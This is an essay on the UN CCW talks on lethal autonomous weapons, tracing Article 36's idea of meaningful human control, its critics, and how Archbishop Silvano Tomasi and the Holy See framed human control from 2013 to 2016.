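# Silvano Tomasi, the Holy See and the idea of meaningful human control over weapons

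## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the Holy See's seat in them

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments first discussed such weapons at the United Nations Human Rights Council in 2013, then at three meetings of experts in Geneva between 2014 and 2016. Most of the governments that spoke at the Geneva meetings wanted people to keep some control over the use of force, and they converged on the phrase "meaningful human control", coined by the British campaign group Article 36. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, also took part. Its representative in Geneva, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, argued for a similar idea in different words.

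### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

The definition above follows the 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* by Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. Heyns chose wording that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, a leading advocate of a ban, already accepted. He added that a robot's "autonomy" is its capacity to operate in an open and changing environment, where its actions may be hard to predict, and has nothing to do with free will or moral agency. An automatic device such as a household appliance, by contrast, works in a structured and predictable environment.

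Specialists describe the human role in an attack in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a weapon system senses its surroundings, processes the data and acts. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike without a human command, as with the armed drones of the time. A human "on the loop" watches the system and can override it. Humans are "out of the loop" if they take no part in the decision to attack once the weapon is running. Heyns doubted that the power to override would always give the supervisor real control, because a machine may complete its processing in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind the result. The supervisor is then effectively out of the loop.

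Whether such weapons already existed in 2013 depended on how strictly one read the definition. Heyns wrote that no state had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, but he listed several systems that came close. The American Phalanx gun automatically detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles and aircraft, and Israel's Harpy seeks out and destroys radar emitters. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, noted that some states and organisations, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), define autonomous weapons in ways that include Phalanx. Phalanx has caused little alarm because navies use it defensively, against objects, in fairly predictable settings.

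Much of the legal argument concerns two duties in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and prohibits both attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Proportionality requires them to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage before attacking, and to hold back if the harm would be excessive. Distinction is difficult for a machine when fighters wear no uniform and can be identified only by their conduct, or when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Proportionality may be harder still. A target's value changes as the fighting develops, and lawyers usually explain the test by appealing to common sense and what a reasonable military commander would do, neither of which is easy to program.

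Heyns allowed that machines might sometimes pass these tests. A frightened soldier may shoot first at an unknown figure, he observed, while a robot can go closer and fire only if fired upon. He thought a system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. He also raised two problems that better engineering would not obviously solve. The first was responsibility. A commander is criminally liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known of it, and few commanders will understand such a weapon's programming well enough to be liable on that basis. The second, which concerned enemy fighters as much as civilians, was whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine determine who dies, even if autonomous weapons saved lives on average.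 If it is, Heyns held, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

He asked the Human Rights Council to call on all states for national moratoria, covering everything from testing to use, until governments had agreed on an international framework. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year. The Council debated his report on 30 May 2013. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* described the debate as the first discussion of the subject by states in an international forum. Twenty states responded individually, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that Wareham coordinated. Six of them, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to take up the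 matter instead.

### The convention and the blinding laser precedent

The convention, or CCW, dates from 1980. It is meant to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The rules on specific weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the unexploded munitions that wars leave behind. Any party may propose a further protocol at any time, so parties can bring weapons that hardly existed in 1980 before the CCW.

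The parties decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes only if nobody objects. A single government can therefore block a proposal that every other government supports, or demand concessions before letting it through. Consensus also applies to procedure. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules for the annual meeting only if the others restricted observers' participation, and the parties ended up meeting informally. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament project of a women's peace organisation, reported this in *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024) and saw in it a pattern of states using consensus to block progress.

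Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could nevertheless point to an earlier success in the CCW. In October 1995, before any army had used a blinding laser weapon, the parties adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Doswald-Beck (1996), then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, gave a history of the protocol in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to establish what the lasers would do to people. By January 1995, twenty-five countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

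Under the consensus rule, a single objection could have blocked the ban. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American laser programmes in May 1995, and members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the US Secretary of Defense announced that his department now supported negotiations. The few states most closely concerned then settled the most disputed article among themselves and presented it as the only possible wording. Many other governments complained that it was weaker than they had wanted but accepted it, and the conference adopted by consensus a ban that the most reluctant states could accept.

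Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons for the Current Discussions* (2014), a memorandum to CCW delegates, drew the parallel for autonomous weapons. The parties had acted on humanitarian grounds without waiting to learn whether or when blinding lasers would prove useful in battle. Armies kept their lasers for range-finding and guidance, so a ban on one use of a technology need not block its other uses. The organisation also credited the protocol with halting American and Chinese development of the weapons. Doswald-Beck described a Chinese device on sale at an arms fair in the spring of 1995, with a leaflet promising that it would injure enemy soldiers' eyes, and an American rifle-mounted laser about to go into production. She thought these products helped the campaign because ministries could no longer dismiss the danger as remote.

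The parallel is weaker for the weapons themselves. A blinding laser is a recognisable device with a particular effect on the body, whereas autonomy, as Boulanin pointed out, is a function that engineers can build into many kinds of weapon, or into a network of them, for very different tasks. Heyns had already warned that restrictions would be harder to draw up than for other arms because of the mixture of multipurpose technologies involved. Protocol IV could allow range-finders by prohibiting only lasers designed to blind. Nobody had an equally simple distinction for autonomy in 2013, which is partly why the talks turned so soon to the human role.

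### From an informal mandate to a formal group

In November 2013 the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who chaired that year's meeting of the CCW's parties, proposed informal talks on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". This is still the official term, usually shortened to LAWS. Gandenberger (2013) describes the negotiations over the text in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*. India secured a reference to the convention's objectives and purposes. Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, also without success. None of the states whose proposals failed vetoed the mandate, and the parties adopted it on 15 November, less than six months after the debate on Heyns's report.

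The mandate was modest. The parties asked for a four-day meeting and a report that the chair would write on his own responsibility, and they set no goal for the discussions. The change of forum also made it harder to address Heyns's worry that police forces and governments might turn such weapons on their own populations. That is a question of human rights law, which fits poorly in a treaty on the conduct of war. For this reason, Austria and Brazil insisted that the CCW talks should not keep other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, from acting.

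| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2013 | Human Rights Council debates Heyns's report |
| 15 November 2013 | CCW parties adopt the mandate for informal talks |
| 13–16 May 2014 | First Meeting of Experts |
| April 2015 | Second Meeting of Experts, lasting five days |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Third Meeting of Experts |
| 12–16 December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference sets up a Group of Governmental Experts |

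Eighty-seven countries attended the first Meeting of Experts, a record for this type of meeting according to the convention's UN staff, and ninety attended the second. Outside specialists opened the sessions with presentations on technology, ethics, law and military operations, and the delegates responded. The parties renewed the meetings year by year. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) covers the meeting that scheduled the third round, with Germany's ambassador Michael Biontino again in the chair. After two rounds, Boulanin counted only nine days of structured discussion and 65 states that had expressed any view since 2013, and he found that most delegations were still learning.

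In December 2016 the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference decided to establish an "open-ended" Group of Governmental Experts, meaning one open to every party. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) quotes the decision. The earlier Meetings of Experts had produced only a chair's summary, which committed no one. The new group could adopt texts in its members' name, and in 2018 and 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles.

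### The Holy See as a party, and Tomasi as its voice

The Holy See has never applied for United Nations membership and has instead been a permanent observer state since 1964, according to Surf Wiki's *Holy See and the United Nations*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. It can still join treaties as states do. Vatican City State's *Accession to international conventions* lists the Geneva Conventions and the Non-Proliferation Treaty among those that the Holy See and the Vatican City State have joined. The Holy See has also joined the CCW, and in December 2002 it accepted an amendment that extended the convention to civil wars, according to *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

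The Holy See's envoy in Geneva has the title Permanent Observer, which is a little misleading at CCW meetings because he speaks there for a party to the treaty, with the same standing as France or Cuba. He also represents the Holy See at the UN's Geneva office, the specialised agencies in the city and the World Trade Organization, and he speaks as an observer in the Human Rights Council. Since the parties to the CCW decide by consensus, the Holy See could in principle block a decision on its own.

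The Holy See's influence has rested partly on having no arms industry to protect and no forces whose options a treaty would narrow. Tomasi called its method "soft power", a diplomacy that relies on persuasion, and said that the Holy See "acts as a voice of conscience", in a passage that the Jesuit magazine America quotes from a collection of his Geneva statements. He was describing his own diplomatic service, but the description fits the kind of intervention he made on weapons.

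Tomasi held the post from 10 June 2003 to 13 February 2016, according to his official Holy See biography, *Tomasi Card. Silvano Maria, C.S*. He was a sociologist by training, had worked for years on migration, and came to Geneva after serving as papal ambassador to Ethiopia and Eritrea. Before the talks on autonomous weapons, his main experience of disarmament concerned cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area and leave many unexploded.

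That campaign began inside the CCW. In June 2006 the delegation of the Holy See (2006) appealed for a moratorium on the use of cluster munitions, arguing that consensus might take time and the victims could not wait. It still preferred to hold the substantive discussions within the CCW. On 1 September Tomasi (2006), in *Intervention by the Holy See at the 15th Meeting*, urged the parties to review what submunitions had done in half a century of wars. He replied to those who defended the weapons as lawful that "all arms are called legitimate before being prohibited or regulated", as the Vatican's news service, VIS (2006), reported. At the close of the Review Conference that November, Tomasi (2006), in *Intervention of the Holy See at the III Review Conference*, acknowledged progress on compliance and membership but said the desired outcome had not been achieved.

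Norway started separate negotiations the same month. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* describes this Oslo Process as a fast track, in which willing governments worked with the ICRC, UN agencies and campaigners and no longer needed the agreement of every CCW party. The Holy See joined the Core Group of states that steered it. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Holy See* credits it with "a leading role" and with seeking the strongest possible treaty. The Monitor is a campaigners' publication and generous to allies, but the Holy See's membership is not in doubt. At the signing ceremony in Oslo, the Holy See (2008) thanked its "partners in the Core Group", Norway above all. How far it changed the text is harder to establish. When the negotiators finished in Dublin on 30 May 2008, Tomasi (2008), in *Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions*, said that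 the Holy See's goals had been met. The Holy See signed and ratified the convention on 3 December 2008.

Tomasi had spent a decade in Geneva when autonomous weapons reached the CCW, and he had seen like-minded states leave that forum and write a treaty elsewhere. Wareham's list of governments' first public statements on the subject dates the Holy See's to 14 November 2013, months after twenty states had answered Heyns in May and the day before the parties adopted the mandate. Gandenberger counted the Holy See among the many supporters of holding the talks.

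Tomasi addressed the first Meeting of Experts on its opening day, 13 May 2014, and was still Permanent Observer at the second. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič replaced him before the third. *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's collection of the Holy See's papers on the subject, includes the statement Jurkovič made as Permanent Observer on 11 April 2016. Two days earlier, Pope Francis had made Tomasi a member of the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace.

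## What Article 36 meant by meaningful human control

### The gap in British policy

Article 36 introduced the phrase in April 2013, a month before the Human Rights Council's debate, in a short paper on British policy. On 26 March Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, had told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had taken a different position two years earlier, in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. The ministry reasoned that once an aircraft could search an area for a type of target and report what it found, letting it fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step. This would be "entirely legal", it said, provided the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles.

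Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) sets these statements side by side. A minister could have defended both, though they look contradictory, because someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. On a loose reading, even an aircraft that picks its own targets is therefore under human control. Astor's promise ruled out very little until the government said how much control it meant. Article 36 added "meaningful" to press for that answer, and "over individual attacks" to specify where the control had to apply. Other ministers had been no more exact. Alistair Burt of the Foreign Office rejected a ban that March on the grounds that existing law was sufficient, while declaring a commitment to "effective control" of the weapons. The Holy See used the same phrase in 2015 for a demand of its own.

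The ministry's doctrine note described the legal rules of distinction and proportionality as problems that would be difficult for a machine to solve, though the ministry expected good enough artificial intelligence in less than 15 years. Article 36 replied that a machine could not solve them, because the law does not define when civilian harm becomes excessive and a commander has to make a moral judgement. It also argued that the law's authority rests on people repeatedly choosing to obey it when they could do otherwise. A machine that cannot disobey does not make that choice, and few people would want to deploy one that can.

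Parts of the idea were older. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with the full phrase but notes that both supporters and opponents of autonomy already spoke of "human control". The US Department of Defense used the term in its 2012 directive, which also asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Earlier still, a 2010 workshop of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, produced the Berlin Statement. *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), a post on the blog Moral Machines, quotes the statement's central demands that machines must not decide on the use of force and that at least one person must be legally accountable for every such decision. According to ICRAC's *Mission Statement*, a majority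 of the participants voted for the text, but they disagreed about its details and the ethics behind it. Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC, and accountability reappears in their 2013 paper.

### Three requirements and the single attack

The paper lists three requirements and leaves room for more. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object is being treated as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

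All this has to hold for each individual attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. An officer who approves a day's mission in the morning has taken a positive action and may well be accountable for all of it, but cannot know who will be standing near the fourth target in the afternoon.

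Article 36 itself raised two kinds of weapon already in service that test these requirements: ship-mounted anti-missile guns such as Phalanx, and sensor-fuzed munitions such as the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which search an area for vehicles and strike what they detect. The usual defence of both is that the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where, or for how long, the weapon operates.

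Somebody has to fire the shell, which is a positive action, and that person can answer for the result. The difficulty is information, because the commander knows the area and the heat signature that the sensor looks for but not which object the shell will hit, and so cannot have a reason for choosing that object. Whether the gun's operator takes a positive action largely depends on how one counts attacks. If defending the ship against a volley of missiles is one attack, switching on the gun may be enough. If each missile is a separate attack, the operator takes no positive action against most of them. Article 36 did not declare either weapon unacceptable, but it complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how narrowly to define the target or the area, which left a slippery slope towards weapons with less and less human control.

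### The papers for the Geneva delegates

In November 2013 Article 36 raised the question at the CCW meeting that adopted the mandate for informal talks. Its memorandum to delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), begins with two cases that fall short of meaningful control. The first is a weapon that roams freely and kills without reporting to anyone, which no state was likely to defend. The second is a weapon with a person in the loop who simply presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on.

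The sensor-fuzed shell discussed in the memorandum identifies a vehicle by a "proxy indicator", engine heat, but tractors, lorries and school buses have warm engines too. Even a perfect indicator would leave a legal problem, because the same object can be a lawful target at one time and place and a protected civilian object at another. Control over such a weapon therefore depends heavily on limits of area and time. If the area is small and fixed and the interval short, the commander should know what else is there, and can weigh the risk to civilians and call off the attack. Article 36 feared that armies would use better sensors to justify wider areas and longer periods. It asked governments to explain how they controlled the weapons they already had, since a state that could not do this could not credibly give assurances about future ones.

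By the third Meeting of Experts, the three requirements had become four elements. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) lists predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. In equally complex environments, a machine that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, which reduces human control. However, a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

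The same paper gives a fuller legal argument for requiring human control over each attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the objective, take precautions, and cancel or suspend the attack in certain circumstances. These duties bind people and apply anew to each attack. Article 36 therefore reads the law as forbidding a machine to go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, however well it performs.

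But the law does not define how large a single attack can be. A strike on several armoured vehicles in a bounded area that the commander knows is plausibly one attack. If the same vehicles are scattered over a much wider area, at some point the commander knows too little to make a legal assessment. Armies with autonomous weapons would be tempted to count ever larger operations as one attack, and Article 36 wanted the requirement of meaningful control to limit this.

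A companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), extends control over a weapon's whole life, from design and training before a war to command during attacks and accountability afterwards. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Richard Moyes the managing partner of Article 36. They argue that control during attacks must lie at the tactical level, so a general's approval of a whole campaign does not count. For accountability, Roff compares advanced autonomous weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines: a commander who failed to train or care for them properly could be guilty of dereliction of duty.

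Roff and Moyes are less strict about intervention. They accept that it may have to come within picoseconds, and from "another system, process, or human". A second machine that stops the first is useful for safety, but it is hard to see how it adds to human control over a particular attack. They also concede that nobody has defined an individual attack in practical terms, and that where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons will be a political choice.

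### The missing words and the vague one

Others soon dropped "over individual attacks". UNIDIR observed in 2014 that "meaningful human control" was circulating without these words, so it could mean control over a weapon system, over its "critical functions" (the Red Cross's term for selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack. The choice matters because a government can claim control over a weapon system if its engineers tested the weapon and an officer switched it on, whereas control over each attack requires someone who knows the circumstances of that attack. UNIDIR urged people who used the phrase to say what they wanted controlled. Roff and Moyes treated the matter as open to negotiation, which was realistic but reopened the most exact part of Article 36's formula.

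Critics focused more on the word "meaningful". Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagined three states that all endorse the principle. One wants informed human approval of every action the weapon takes, another accepts a supervisor who can veto actions, and the third considers the original programming sufficient control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a clear definition the phrase might become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only appears to resolve the issue. The law professors Anderson and Waxman (2017) expected each side to read its own policy into the phrase. The United States could accept the standard by arguing that its weapons already met it, campaigners could interpret it as ruling out every truly autonomous system, and other military powers could press it on their rivals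 while secretly building such weapons.

Article 36 answered in 2016 that this criticism misses the point. It argued that "meaningful" marks what governments still have to negotiate, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave just as much open. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is broader and suggests human meaning instead of administrative procedure. In another paper, *Evaluating human control*, it observed that the word arguably brings in the right to dignity, while "sufficient" implies a minimum. UNIDIR pointed out that the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

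Crootof even counts the vagueness as a strength, because states can agree on a principle first and define it through practice. One of Crootof's examples shows the limits of this. Campaigners argued that the legal ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature already covered anti-personnel landmines. The United States replied that mines which destroy or deactivate themselves were not unlawful as such, and the agreed principle did not settle the argument. A vague phrase is a reasonable way to start negotiations, but the replies do little to answer Anderson and Waxman's worry about how those negotiations would end.

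### Weapons already in use

Another complaint is that the standard describes an ideal world. Scharre made this complaint in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) about the minimum conditions that ICRAC had proposed at the first Meeting of Experts. ICRAC asked for full awareness of the target area, active participation with time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Scharre wrote that these conditions, read strictly, would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult".

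Horowitz and Scharre developed the point the following year. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and only sensor data to rely on. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can engage incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision without a person approving each shot. A definition of meaningful human control that ruled out such weapons would not capture what is new about autonomy, and the states that own them would be unlikely to adopt it.

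| Proposal | What the human must know | What the human must do | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Adequate information on target, context, aims and effects | Start the attack by a positive action | Accountability |
| ICRAC, 2014 | The full situation in the target area, including changes since planning | Take an active part, with time to deliberate | Means of rapid suspension or abortion |
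| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful | Make an informed, conscious decision | Tested weapon, trained operators |
| Article 36, 2016 | Accurate information on aim, technology and context | Judge and act in time, with a potential to intervene | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accountability |

The objection is much weaker against Article 36 than against ICRAC. Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness, and their own first two components are close to Article 36's position. Article 36 had also begun with weapons in service and asked how people controlled them. But this flexibility also lets a government call its information adequate for nearly any weapon it wants to keep.

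Crootof adds that a strict standard could do harm, because a commander might have to send a piloted bomber where a precision-guided munition would put fewer soldiers and civilians at risk. Crootof would therefore treat the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as a minimum, and reject any reading of meaningful control that increased the danger to soldiers or civilians.

### Human control or better results

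Anderson and Waxman go further than Crootof. They argue that under the core principles of the law of war, conduct is judged by its effects, whereas meaningful human control requires a particular way of fighting. If a machine could one day cause less harm on its own, the rule would prevent the better result. They accept that people killed by a machine's decision may lose some dignity, but think that reducing the number of deaths matters more. In their view, the law should be neutral between human and machine.

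Article 36 argues that existing law requires human judgement over each attack. This does not fully answer Anderson and Waxman, who also ask what the law ought to require. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Shany and Shereshevsky argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. In 2013, Heyns had left open whether better compliance would make them acceptable. Trials of the weapons could show which side is right about civilian casualties, but not whether it matters in itself that a human decides.

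### Scholarship of 2025 and 2026

Attempts to define the concept more exactly have not produced an agreed standard. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, proposed a test of time, geography and discernment, the first two of which were limits that Article 36 described in its 2013 memorandum. Yet *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), on commanding teams of soldiers and machines, still reports standards that range from direct oversight to control through programming, similar to the range among Crootof's three states. *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), by a US Army War College fellow, urges the US government to adopt a clear, operational definition.

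The older dispute about weapons already in service also continues. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that an expansive definition of autonomous weapons covers anti-radiation missiles, point-defence systems and many loitering munitions. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies meaningful human control to artificial intelligence in general and explains "meaningful" by the human intent behind a system's design and use. This broadens the term without making it easier to apply to a weapon such as an artillery shell.

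*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing control with command because it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a control requirement. Article 36 wanted those restrictions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) instead keeps the concept of meaningful human control and turns it into a weighted score. The ability to override the system counts for 0.30, understanding it and predicting its actions for 0.25 each, and time to intervene and later auditing for 0.10 each. The weights are illustrative, and the authors found no published study that had established weights for these five dimensions. The score measures a state's control over a system, so a high score would not show that anyone had judged a particular attack.

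## What Tomasi and the Holy See said about human control

### From drones to "meaningful human intervention"

Tomasi's statement to the CCW on 14 November 2013 discussed autonomous weapons only in its opening. The rest concerned armed drones, on which the Holy See had not spoken publicly before, according to the introduction to a post by Abi Ghanem (2013), the Holy See's disarmament attaché. These drones have human pilots, but in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013*, Tomasi (2013) still saw "the potential for removing the essential human component from the process". Software was taking over more of the steps in finding and attacking a target, and a pilot thousands of kilometres away had to decide from a screen. Tomasi wanted the people who made these decisions to be trained and well informed, with enough time to reach a sound ethical judgement. Article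 36 similarly called for adequate information and objected to an operator who merely presses a button.

Six months later, at the first Meeting of Experts, he proposed a rule for autonomous weapons. He asked whether machines could replace humans in decisions over life and death if their programming made them comply with the law of war. He answered that they could not, in the text published in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014): "Meaningful human intervention over such decisions must always be present." He also spoke of "meaningful human involvement" in lethal decision-making, apparently in the same sense. He did not define "meaningful", but "always" means that a person must be involved in every decision to kill. This is close to Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks, although Tomasi was concerned with decisions about people's lives, so his rule does not obviously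 apply to an attack on an unmanned radar station.

He also had practical worries. Smaller states and armed groups probably could not develop complex autonomous weapons, but they could copy them once a large state had done the work. A government that risked none of its own soldiers would face fewer political consequences at home for going to war. Tomasi cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a reason to act before the technology spread.

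In November 2014, in *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, Tomasi (2014) asked the parties to renew the mandate and keep an official record of the discussions. He also told them that talks on autonomous weapons did not excuse the CCW from discussing drones. He added nothing on human control.

### "Effective control" in 2015

By April 2015 the Holy See's demand for human control had shifted from the decision to the weapon itself. In the text published by Vatican Radio (2015), Tomasi advised the second Meeting of Experts to prohibit systems that have lethal capacity and "escape effective human control". He explained that the prohibition was aimed less at autonomy than at the combination of lethal capacity with a possible loss of control. In a longer paper, reprinted by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, the Holy See's mission in Geneva concluded that automatic or partly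 autonomous weapons could therefore also fall under the ban.

The mission used an unusual definition of autonomy. Heyns called a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The 2015 paper calls a weapon autonomous if it can "innovate" by adopting behaviour that the responsible user has neither foreseen nor prescribed. Such a weapon can by definition escape control, so the case for banning it follows directly. A weapon that chooses its own targets within fixed limits is not autonomous in this sense.

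Intervening in a decision and keeping a system under control are therefore different requirements, and a weapon can meet either without the other. For example, a munition might circle over two square kilometres for twenty minutes and strike any tank it finds. If it reliably stays within those limits, its commander has it under control, but nobody has decided to kill the crew of a particular tank. Conversely, an operator might intervene in each decision by approving every shot of a remote-controlled gun, but if the gun's software keeps changing how it recognises and tracks targets, the gun may do something that nobody foresaw.

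In 2015 Tomasi still spoke of moral judgement and the encounter with another person's face, which are reasons for a human being to intervene and decide about each death. The ban he proposed was narrower than these reasons implied, because it would have allowed a predictable machine to kill.

On the other hand, "effective" could be very strict. The mission held that nobody should use an armed robot without an assurance that it will never do what its user has forbidden. It then conceded that no software can give this assurance absolutely, because of theoretical limits on what anyone can establish about a program in advance, and because of bugs and hacking. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out many guided missiles. "Effective" presumably leaves some margin, but the mission did not say how much.

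### The conditions of April 2016

The Holy See became more specific in a working paper of 7 April 2016, by which time Jurkovič was Permanent Observer. It returned to a definition of autonomous weapons close to Heyns's. Human control over a robot with some autonomy can be "significant", it held, if three conditions are met:

- A human supervisor can switch off the autonomous mode at any time.
- The environment is fully bounded and known, including the people and objects in it and all likely events.
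- All the robot's possible behaviours are known.

Suppose an army mounts a machine gun on a tower inside a fenced ammunition depot and programs it to fire at night on anyone who crosses the inner fence. An officer in the guardroom watches the sensors and can switch the gun to manual at any moment, which satisfies the condition on supervision. The depot has fixed boundaries and the army knows who works there, but it must also know what is likely to happen. Its planners have to allow for a conscript climbing the fence after an evening in town, or an attacker crossing it with his hands up. The software is fixed and permits only four actions: track, warn, fire and hold. The relevant condition concerns this whole range of behaviour, so it doesn't matter that nobody can predict which action the gun will take on a given night.

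If the army lets the software learn from each intruder, that range is no longer known and the control is no longer significant. If it puts the gun on a vehicle and sends it into a town, the environment is no longer known either. Speed is a less obvious problem. A gun that fires half a second after detecting someone gives the officer no time to use the switch, and the conditions do not clearly exclude this.

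Even a slow gun that meets every condition set out in 2016 will shoot a man whom no person has decided to kill. Those conditions alone do not forbid this, although Tomasi's 2014 rule does. The Holy See probably did not mean to allow such a gun, because it objects in the same 2016 paper to delegating the decision of life or death to a machine. In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Mauri (2020) takes the stricter view, reading the Holy See as requiring human control "in each particular engagement".

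| Date | Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | "essential human component" | Decisions by drone operators and commanders |
| May 2014 | "meaningful human intervention", "meaningful human involvement" | Every decision over life and death |
| April 2015 | "effective control", "effective human control" | The weapon, which must not be able to leave its set limits |
| April 2016 | "significant" human control | Supervision, environment and possible behaviours |

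The exact phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in any of these texts, in Tomasi's statement of November 2014, or in Jurkovič's statement of 11 April 2016, which called for a ban without discussing control. The working paper comes closest, and the difference may be due to translation. French speakers use *significatif* where English speakers say "meaningful", and the usual term appears in the 2017 collection once as "significant" human supervision and once as "meaningful". Mauri treats the two expressions as equivalent.

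### Dominique Lambert's report

The phrase "meaningful human control" appears in the main report of the 2017 collection, by Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur in Belgium. Lambert took it from the CCW discussions and explained "meaningful", Article 36's word, as "effective", the Holy See's word. The mission's 2015 paper names no individual author, but Lambert's report shares several of its examples. Both warn of software that leaves rare disasters out of its risk calculations, though only the paper ties this to financial robots. Both also cite the philosopher Paul Ricoeur on the judge as someone who humanises the law. Either Lambert contributed to the paper or he drew on it. Abi Ghanem, the mission's disarmament attaché, translated Lambert's report into English.

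Lambert explained more fully than the mission what a supervisor must oversee. He called supervision "strong" if humans can intervene in what the machine does and control its programming and learning. Someone who can stop a weapon but cannot influence what it learns has only "weak" supervision, which Lambert did not consider meaningful. Like Heyns, he thought a supervisor with no time to react is in practice out of the loop.

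Lambert's proposed ban covers "innovative" armed robots, whose programming or learning no human supervises. It leaves out a weapon that runs a fixed, human-written program and attacks without supervision, although Lambert also insisted that people must not hand vital decisions to objects. As in 2015, the ban is narrower than the principle, which applies to every killing and not only to those by unpredictable machines.

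### Why obeying the law would not be enough

The Holy See argues on moral grounds that a decision to kill calls for certain human qualities, and that nobody can program those qualities into a machine. It concludes that a machine should not make such a decision, even if the machine would comply with the law of war.

Tomasi named compassion and insight in 2014 and added prudence in 2015. Compassion matters because it can prevent a killing that the law allows. He cited studies of soldiers suggesting that people are innately averse to taking life, and later cited the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that encountering another person's face awakens moral conscience. Prudence, in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, is the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular cases. An officer needs it to work out what a rule means and which features of a situation are relevant. The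 mission argued that a person sometimes has to break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit.

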